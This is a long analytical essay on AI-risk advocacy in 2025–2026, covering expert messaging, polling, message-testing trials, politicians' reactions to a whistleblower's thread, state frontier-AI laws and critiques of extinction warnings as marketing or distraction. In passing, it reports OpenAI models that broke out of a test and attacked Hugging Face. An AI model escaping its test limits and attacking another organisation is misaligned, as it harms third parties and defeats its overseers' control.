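### Whether experts should act as influencers

People who want the public to worry about AI disagree about whether such campaigns are wise. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the movement's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could ruin both. He also fears that a broad coalition would take up causes such as data centres and child safety and stop talking about extinction.

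Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, called this a kind of "anti-politics". He said that Congress will pass laws about AI one way or another, and that the groups that turn up will shape them. Sherman wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. Singh said that his parents could understand the danger if someone explained it. A Seismic Foundation poll found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI. Leicht's opponents conclude that people worried about extinction have to join a coalition to get attention, but the same result suggests that the other members could easily outvote them.

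A former physicist who now works on ControlAI's messaging advises experts who have an audience to say "that's outside my expertise" about other subjects and to keep those opinions for friends. The argument divides public speakers into influencers, whom people follow partly for their opinions on everything, and professionals, whom people listen to for their knowledge of one subject. An AI expert who comments on an unrelated political dispute will change few minds about it. But listeners on the other side may stop trusting the expert about AI as well, and the industry's lobbyists can quote the remark to politicians on that side for years.

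His example is a conversation between Hinton and Sanders in which Hinton made several political digs. Sanders probably agreed with them, but he ignored them and steered Hinton back to AI. The ControlAI writer thinks Sanders understood that Hinton was useful to him as a Nobel laureate and much less useful as one more critic of his opponents. Sanders may also just have wanted to stay on the subject.

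The advice is most persuasive for someone like Hinton, whose audience includes people from both parties. Suppose an expert's listeners are split evenly between the parties, and a partisan remark drives away a fifth of those in one party. The expert loses a tenth of the audience and gains little, since the people who liked the remark were already listening. The advice is less persuasive for a beauty influencer who starts talking about AI, because she has no scientific credibility to lose and her followers may want to know what she thinks about everything.

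Some advocates reject the advice even for experts. They point out that scientists who tried to sound neutral about climate change and vaccines lost much of the public's trust anyway. Listeners are good at guessing a speaker's politics, and may trust someone less for hiding them. One advocate suggested that partisan experts would do no harm if there were some on each side, because everyone could hear the warning from a political ally. That would require the experts to be roughly balanced, and a Republican who heard Hinton first might stop listening before hearing a Republican expert.

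CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the Berkeley bootcamp, suspects that by avoiding politics, the organisers can reach only people who already agree with them. The organisers offered no moral argument about issues that people outside their circle already cared about, such as the power of billionaires for the left or the weakening of family life for the right. Green's and Oganah's viewers are a partial counterexample, since they came for science or career advice and heard about AI from someone they already trusted.

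## How public attention becomes policy influence

For a widely seen warning to change the law, some of the people who see it have to become worried enough that politicians notice. Someone then has to give the politicians a workable proposal, which has to survive lobbying, votes and perhaps a governor's veto. Well-known people can help at each stage, but they need a different kind of standing for each.

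### From attention to concern

Hinton's Nobel Prize offers an early test of whether attention makes people worry. In November 2023, 43% of the 1,989 American adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. About a year later, less than two months after the prize, YouGov surveyed another 1,110 adults and the share was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. Concern might have fallen further without the prize, but the prize clearly didn't cause a surge in alarm.

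Far more people saw Coxon's thread in September 2026, and pollsters immediately began asking about AI risk. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In early summer, only 27% of registered voters had said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The 27% and 73% figures don't show a rise, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

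The one question Quinnipiac asked both before and after the thread was whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought it would, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September 53% did, a difference small enough to be chance. The question is a poor measure of fear of extinction, because someone who had just begun to fear it could still expect AI to be useful at work until then. But the results suggest that the thread, the most widely seen warning so far, left people's general opinion of AI about the same.

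That opinion had already grown more negative by March, when the figure was 11 points higher than a year before. Semafor reports a similar change in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, where the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in June 2026 that they worried about the growing use of AI, up from 68% in 2023.

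Fear of extinction has changed most clearly along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. A comparison over three years can't show how much of the rise came from Coxon's thread. But after three years of warnings from Nobel laureates, company heads and former employees, conservatives as a group were no more worried than before. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split between the parties later in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

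Some campaigners had expected this and looked for speakers whom conservatives already trusted. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes how Amy Kremer, a longtime supporter of Donald Trump, became a leading figure in Humans First, which published a letter calling for careful regulation. Kremer has standing with an audience that Hinton may never reach, but the September polls show no sign yet that such efforts have changed many minds.

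### Why worried people seldom act

Politicians respond more to issues that decide votes than to issues that merely worry people. In the survey of 3,008 voters that Jain reported, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Although 27% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 25% thought so and left AI out of their top two, leaving only about 2% who thought so and included it.

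A voter who expects extinction from AI but sees no candidate with a plan to prevent it might sensibly vote on rents or healthcare. Others may tell a pollster that extinction is likely without having thought much about it. In late November 2026, Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue was still not extremely important to them.

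Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, tested which warnings about AI make people act. In its funding request on the website Manifund, it proposed randomly assigning people to eight groups, most of which would read about different harms, such as job losses, surveillance or extinction. It would then measure what people intended to do and whether they did anything, such as signing a petition. The trial was completed in March 2026 with 3,467 British participants. The researchers registered their plan in advance to guard against picking a favourable analysis afterwards.

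| Harm that participants read about | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

A top score of 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the results to the most effective message. If so, the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and the table shows the order of the messages but not the size of their effects. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. If the trial kept to eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With a signing rate near 25%, two groups of that size could differ by almost six percentage points by chance. The gap between the scores for environmental harms and extinction is therefore more trustworthy than the order of the messages in between.

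In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had also found extinction to be the weakest theme, overall and in every demographic group, when they tested messages on 1,063 people. Their strongest themes were jobs and children, whereas job losses did only moderately well in the British trial. Which theme works best may depend on the country, the exact wording or what was in the news that week.

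Trippenbach and colleagues give three explanations for why extinction is a weak message. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. And they remember and care about things they can connect with their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and Coxon's thread fits poorly with the first, since enormous numbers of people shared its message about everyone dying. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that they had expected a bold message to catch attention before people dismissed it, and that reading a post is not political action.

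Public protests seem to fit the same pattern. The campaign group PauseAI held its largest protest to date in London in February 2026, drawing about 300 people. More than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the developers then dropped the project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because joining a march takes far more time than signing a petition. But the petitioners were also opposing a nearby project that, unlike superintelligence, could be stopped locally.

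Campaigners could combine messages about current harms with messages about catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one sequence worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI models that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and then turned to catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and people who respond well to a message may not act on it, but the result suggests that ordinary listeners will follow an argument about catastrophe if it starts with something they recognise.

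Critics in AI ethics fear that warnings about existential risk will draw attention away from current harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and disinformation. This is good evidence about readers, but it doesn't settle whether a minister with limited time for AI would spend it on extinction instead of bias.

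### Whether it matters who gives the warning

All these tests varied the message. To test the effect of standing, researchers would have to attribute the same paragraph to different speakers, such as a Nobel laureate, the head of a frontier lab, an unknown former employee and a local doctor. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of Coxon's effect came from who he was.

In a study described by King's College London, participants read expert commentary on how AI might affect society, and their opinions had shifted significantly when researchers asked again days later. The commentary moved opinion both for and against AI. For example, people who began as sceptics of AI in government became more supportive after reading about its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which people became more supportive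 of AI when they learned that scientists agreed on its value. This suggests that expert agreement is persuasive, but people who warn about extinction can't claim such agreement while LeCun and Hinton contradict each other in public.

Older research suggests that fame may matter less than personal acquaintance. Trippenbach and colleagues point to studies of American elections in the 1940s, which found that voters took their cues mainly from people they knew who followed politics. Climate campaigners have built a British organisation, Climate Outreach, around a similar idea. It studies what different audiences care about and trains people those audiences trust. *Messages, frames and messengers* argues that AI safety has nothing comparable.

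### What politicians said in September 2026

American politicians reacted to Coxon's thread within days. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* collected the first responses. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to establish oversight of advanced models. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic should have to postpone selling shares to the public until someone had investigated "the claims of the whistleblower".

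Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and described Coxon's message as a collection of existing fears in one well-written tweet. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the potential harms. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court over limits on military use of its models, and Michael said the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The dispute gave him a reason to belittle a warning that Anthropic's own staff endorsed, but he was right that Coxon had offered few new facts.

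It is unclear how much of this reaction Coxon caused, since Sanders had been preparing for it for months. His video with Jeffrey Ladish had already gone viral by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By the end of the week of the thread, Axios reported that he had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Trahan's colleagues had also already written the bill she named.

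Preparation in Washington began earlier. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI for senators, including one about doomsday scenarios. From 2023 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that received money from donors worried about AI, placed fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their models to a federal evaluation programme.

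Events had also influenced some lawmakers before Coxon spoke. *The Impact*, MFStrategies' newsletter for political campaigns, reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the attack on Hugging Face by calling for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. Casar could cite an actual incident, which is often more useful to a legislator than someone else's fear.

Cruz's reaction is the best evidence that the viral moment mattered. In 2025 he championed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. If a politician with that record calls the danger frightening, the Overton window has probably moved, meaning that the range of positions politicians can voice without serious political damage has changed. But his remark doesn't commit him to any action. It would be much stronger evidence if he had sponsored a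 bill that imposed duties on the labs.

The thread probably determined when politicians spoke, and earlier work on bills and briefings determined what they could propose. In the second week of September, a senator who had never met anyone in the field could have offered little except alarm. But some of those bills and briefings had gone largely unnoticed for a long time. The thread did little to help Sacks, who asked for something nobody had prepared. Anthropic still sold its shares on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever.

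### Access without a law in Britain

In Britain, campaigners have won political support through patient briefing, with little public pressure. A team of three from ControlAI, which also sponsors videos, met members of Parliament one by one and persuaded more than a hundred, from several parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. Its supporters credit the group with two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a government bill in March 2026. In August 2025, more than 60 politicians signed an open letter from PauseAI's British branch accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Several signatories later spoke in a parliamentary debate on the subject.

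None of this produced a law on frontier AI. Britain's long-promised AI bill kept stalling. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that, a month after Coxon's thread, the government wanted to lead on frontier AI safety but could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover. In the week of the warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* noted that the British public had become more worried.

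Ministers who regulate have to answer to the Treasury, to companies that might invest elsewhere and to Washington, whereas backbenchers risk little by signing a statement. Foreign governments can also limit what Britain achieves. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain could use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. ControlAI's hundred parliamentarians have no influence over either government.

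### From argument to office

A few writers and researchers became officials themselves instead of doing the slow work of persuading officials. In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI companies, published an essay in the Financial Times titled *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He had seen the competition from the inside and wanted governments to take control of it. Two months later, the British government made him chair of its new taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that frontier labs build.

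The essay made Hogarth a natural candidate for the post, but the government had already announced the taskforce in March, a month before the essay appeared. In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many other people published alarmed essays that spring without getting a government job. Hogarth also knew the industry, had money of his own and could recruit researchers who would normally never work for a civil servant's pay.

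Hogarth influenced policy in office, but not in the way he had asked for. The taskforce he chaired became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It has no power to stop a company from releasing a model, and it depended from the start on companies' willingness to give it access. Governments in other countries copied the institute, but the race Hogarth had wanted to slow down went faster. A chair who needs the labs' cooperation also can't easily keep telling newspapers that the labs are endangering humanity.

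His position also let him raise the standing of others. In September 2023 he appointed Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, to the taskforce's advisory board. Two months later, at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park, governments agreed that Bengio would lead a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. This became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, with contributions from about a hundred experts and the backing of some 30 countries.

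Bengio has firm opinions about what governments should do, but the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, makes no policy recommendations. On loss of control, it records that some experts find the idea implausible, some expect it to happen, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. That is much milder than what Bengio says under his own name. Because the report is cautious, officials can cite it without taking sides. He can still speak out elsewhere, as his appeal to lab employees in October 2026 shows, but the more he campaigns, the easier it becomes for a government that dislikes the report to call him an activist.

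In April 2024, the US Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. A year earlier, as a private researcher free to say what he liked, he had published detailed estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. A federal official whose institute tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs has good reasons to talk about test methods instead. The Trump administration later dropped "safety" from the institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

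On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's thread, Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. The company must have arranged this earlier, since appointing a director takes more than a day. Journalists covering his warning that week introduced him by his positions. The Next Web called him a former head of safety at the Commerce Department's centre, and Axios mentioned his old job at OpenAI and his new seat on its board. These positions gave readers who had never heard of his research a reason to take his warning seriously.

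Unlike outside critics, he can now question OpenAI's managers and see internal evidence, but directors normally have to keep such information confidential. He still published his warning about loss of control in the week he joined. It isn't yet clear whether he would speak publicly if he learned something alarming about a particular model. If he says nothing, outsiders won't be able to tell whether he found no problem, solved one in private or lost an argument.

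Dean Ball took the same route from the other side of the debate. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he had argued against heavy regulation of AI, especially a California bill that Hinton and Bengio supported. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as an adviser in April 2025, stopped publishing the newsletter, and helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which appeared in July. He left in August, moved to a think tank and started writing again.

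The Action Plan shows what a writer can achieve by taking office at the right moment. Ball had spent more than a year working out detailed positions in public, so the administration knew his views. It also wanted roughly what he wanted, whereas Hogarth had less in common with Sunak's government, and Christiano less still with Trump's. After Ball left, he could praise and criticise as he chose. He commended the restraint of a later Californian bill, and in 2026 he attacked the administration's treatment of Anthropic in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Readers gave his criticism more weight because he had worked in the administration.

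### The counter-lobbying of 2024

Lawmakers' concern can also fade. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, wrote that AI "freaks me out" and called for regulation. By the spring of 2024 he was co-chair of the House task force on AI, and he told Politico that being scared of frontier models wasn't enough reason to legislate. Before backing a law, he wanted to know exactly which danger it was meant to prevent.

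Politico attributed such changes to a new lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Their lobbyists argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Jay Obernolte, a Republican and the task force's other chair, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers, which did not include "an army of evil robots".

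The order of events fits Politico's explanation but doesn't prove it. Obernolte, who also has a background in computing, may have agreed with IBM before he met its lobbyists. More than a year had passed since Lieu's article without a disaster, which would calm many people. Lieu's request was reasonable, since a legislator needs more than famous scientists and frightening numbers to decide what to put in a bill.

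Two years later, the attack on Hugging Face gave advocates a much better answer, because Casar's proposals for testing and disclosure followed directly from what had gone wrong. No scientist's prestige could have substituted for that direct connection. But lawmakers could also have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure, so some standing may still have been necessary for them to connect it with the larger danger.

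### From access to law

American states have gone further than Congress. The details of the New York and Illinois laws below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Bill | Main requirements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | safety plans and a means of shutdown for models that cost over $100 million to train; the state could sue over catastrophic harm | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
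| California, SB 53 | published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | became law in July 2026 |

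SB 1047 had the most famous supporters. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote to Newsom in its favour, Musk endorsed it, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking him to approve it. The bill passed both houses of the legislature, but OpenAI, Meta, several Democratic members of Congress and the prominent Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security.

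After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to lead an advisory group on rules for frontier AI. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put much of this into SB 53. The letters from Hinton and Bengio may have helped SB 1047 pass the legislature and kept attention on the issue after the veto. But Li, who had opposed SB 1047, had more direct influence on the text of SB 53, which became law, because she had standing with the governor, who could veto it.

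Wiener probably deserves more credit than any of the scientists, even though most people following the debate about AI risk still knew Hinton's name and not his. After his first bill failed, he accepted a weaker version, which became law. State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes played a similar part in New York. Their bill was also weakened, since the version the legislature passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum in the final law.

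Governors had signed all three laws before Coxon resigned, so he can take no credit for them, but he could still affect how long they last. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and some members of Congress want to suspend state rules on developing AI models for several years. After September 2026, a politician who wants to remove the few existing duties on frontier labs has to explain this to a public that wants more of them. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

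Most Americans don't want to go as far as Yudkowsky or even Sanders. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Slowing development is closer to the "pacing" that company heads had begun to talk about than to a ban.

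The elections of November 2026 gave voters a chance to act on these opinions. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI. But Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, as one would expect if few people rank it among their most important issues. No one has shown that any scientist, writer or former employee changed the result of a race.

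Transformer still thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely, though it would need Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committee chairs will choose the witnesses, so people who already have standing with congressional Democrats are likely to gain more in 2027.

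## How opponents challenge the motives and standing of public figures

Most listeners judge a warning about AI by who gives it, so critics often attack the person. They say that people who warn of extinction are advertising AI, distracting the public from harm it already does, or speaking for a small circle of donors. A few opponents have also used subpoenas, campaign money and, in one case, invented reporters.

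### Whether the warnings are advertising

Coxon wrote in his thread that the fear inside the labs was "not a marketing stunt". A month later Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. He argues that AI companies have to justify enormous investment, and that people will assume a machine able to wipe out civilisation can also handle their emails. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) is harsher, claiming that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented funding. Serazio's argument is harder to refute because he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

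The charge was not new, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so its staff's statements had an obvious commercial context. Two days after Coxon's thread, Peck (2026) reported analysts' and investors' reactions in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought fear of AI could help sales, since companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. He added that a company about to sell shares wants attention. An analyst at S&P said the end of civilisation didn't come up in his meetings. Investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared the talk would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's.

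So one analyst described how the warnings might raise Anthropic's value, another ignored them, and some investors thought they might lower it. Market prices don't show which effect the warnings had either. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that AI stocks fell during the week of the warnings, which is the opposite of what advertising is meant to achieve, though stocks fall for many reasons. Anthropic's sale in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The warnings evidently didn't scare investors away, but nobody knows what they would have paid if Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing.

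Some of Serazio's research fits his argument poorly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. If companies believed that fear of extinction sells, one might expect their commercials to hint at it. He could answer that companies use talk of apocalypse to attract investors rather than customers, but then the emails are a bad example.

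TechCrunch's editors disagreed about the marketing charge in a discussion that 凤凰网 summarised in September. Kirsten Korosec thought that reports of models escaping their limits could unintentionally serve as a display of strength. Sean O'Kane answered that the recent incidents didn't look like planned publicity. An internal OpenAI model that attacks another company suggests that OpenAI doesn't fully control what it builds, and a company is unlikely to want to advertise that.

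The usual reply to the marketing charge is that the fear is older than the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate PR stunt was "demonstrably false" because these concerns go back decades (openparliament.ca). He allowed that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and he listed the desire for "tons of money" among their reasons for building AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that Amodei was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is defending his own side.

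This shows that the companies did not invent the fear to sell anything. It doesn't explain how often their leaders repeat it, or when. It also doesn't rule out selection without dishonesty, in which people who believe AI will be immensely powerful are more likely to found AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund them.

Alexander's better evidence comes from people with no AI product to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, and the question covered more than extinction. Still, estimates like Hubinger's "over 10%" are common outside the labs, so his job at Anthropic isn't needed to explain his.

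Another possible commercial motive is to use fear to obtain favorable laws. Days after the share sale, Wilcox (2026) accused Anthropic in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* of a long campaign to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules. He pointed to federal restrictions that could hurt its competitors, and to the suspicion it had cast on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This charge has to be judged law by law. The state laws passed so far put their main duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and leave small rivals mostly alone. A rule against open-weight models would better support the charge, because it would remove cheap competition while doing Anthropic little harm.

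### What a motive can show

Evidence that someone profits from a claim affects how much weight their word deserves, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. A disinterested expert would warn about it 80% of the time if it is real and 20% if it isn't. A warning from that expert multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so the listener should now put the chance at 50%.

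Now suppose the expert's employer profits from alarm, so that half the time the expert would give the warning whatever the evidence. This expert warns 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. The warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the listener's estimate that the danger is real from 20% to about 27%. If the expert would always warn, the listener learns nothing and stays at 20%. The motive never lowers the estimate below 20%, so showing that Amodei benefits from alarm gives listeners a reason to discount what he says, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

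Unlike a motive to speak up, a motive to keep quiet need not make a warning weaker evidence. If a disinterested expert would warn 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, but half the time stays silent because an employer would punish the warning, those rates fall to 40% and 10%. The ratio is still four to one, so the expert's warning is worth as much as before. That is why people who defend Kokotajlo and Coxon mention their shares so often. Alexander puts the amount Kokotajlo risked at $2 million. This defence doesn't apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic when they spoke.

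All of this concerns testimony, where the listener relies on someone's word. But anyone can examine Hinton's argument that copies of a digital system can pool what they learn, and its quality doesn't depend on who pays him.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) treats attacks on the character of people who raise an alarm as noise, which a good institution filters out unless it bears on the credibility of the advice. He also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude ceiling for the risk to the whole species. By that standard, a listener could discount everything AI companies say and still have reason to look into the danger.

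Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has an interest in people taking the subject seriously. His principle is also more useful for deciding whether to investigate a risk than for deciding what to do next. A ban on large training runs has drawbacks too, and someone has to weigh them. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) reach much the same conclusion as Price. They argue that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

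### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Lennard doesn't much care whether the company heads are sincere. She writes in The Intercept that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harm that AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings of September 2026 came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Others on the left disagreed. On the same day, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

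Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects more to the quality of the evidence. According to the institute's summary of a WIRED article of 10 November 2026, she separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and points to the established field of risk assessment, which has rigorous methods and standards. The p(doom) figures are guesses and don't meet those standards.

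But Price's main example, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, suggests that informal judgement can be useful. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers guessed the rate was about one in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, so the engineers' guess was far closer to the actual rate than the official target was. The engineers, however, knew the hardware and had seen seals damaged on earlier flights, and nobody has any such experience of a superintelligence.

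The claim that extinction talk distracts people can mean several things, and researchers have properly tested only one of them, the effect on individual readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, and found no consistent loss of concern about present harms. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

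| Date | Participants | How extinction headlines changed ratings of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them: up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | their impact seemed smaller: down 0.42 on a ten-point scale; their likelihood seemed higher: up 0.36 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | no clear change in capability, likelihood or impact |

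The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both February and June. But participants in every group of the June experiment still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that supports the distraction charge. It just missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. In June the same measure rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten. A small distraction effect is possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least among people who have just read five headlines.

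Years of coverage might have an effect that five headlines don't. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could also give everything a high rating, while an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Most critics are complaining about those choices, which the experiments don't cover.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes how a distraction of that kind could have worked in Europe. In early 2023, politicians negotiating the EU's AI Act were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. The open letters followed. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had written in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to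 weaken much of the Act. He contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which defended itself by calling for more research on present harm.

His account shows the order of events and that the extinction sentence reached the Commission's leadership, but not that the sentence weakened the Act. Companies also lobbied against the Act over cost and competitiveness, and they could have made those arguments even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

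Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs in American law that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, and found little. Newsom vetoed the California bill about catastrophic risk but signed several about deepfakes and other current problems, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk for the surge in investment. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the open letters, so sceptical readers may want to check the examples themselves.

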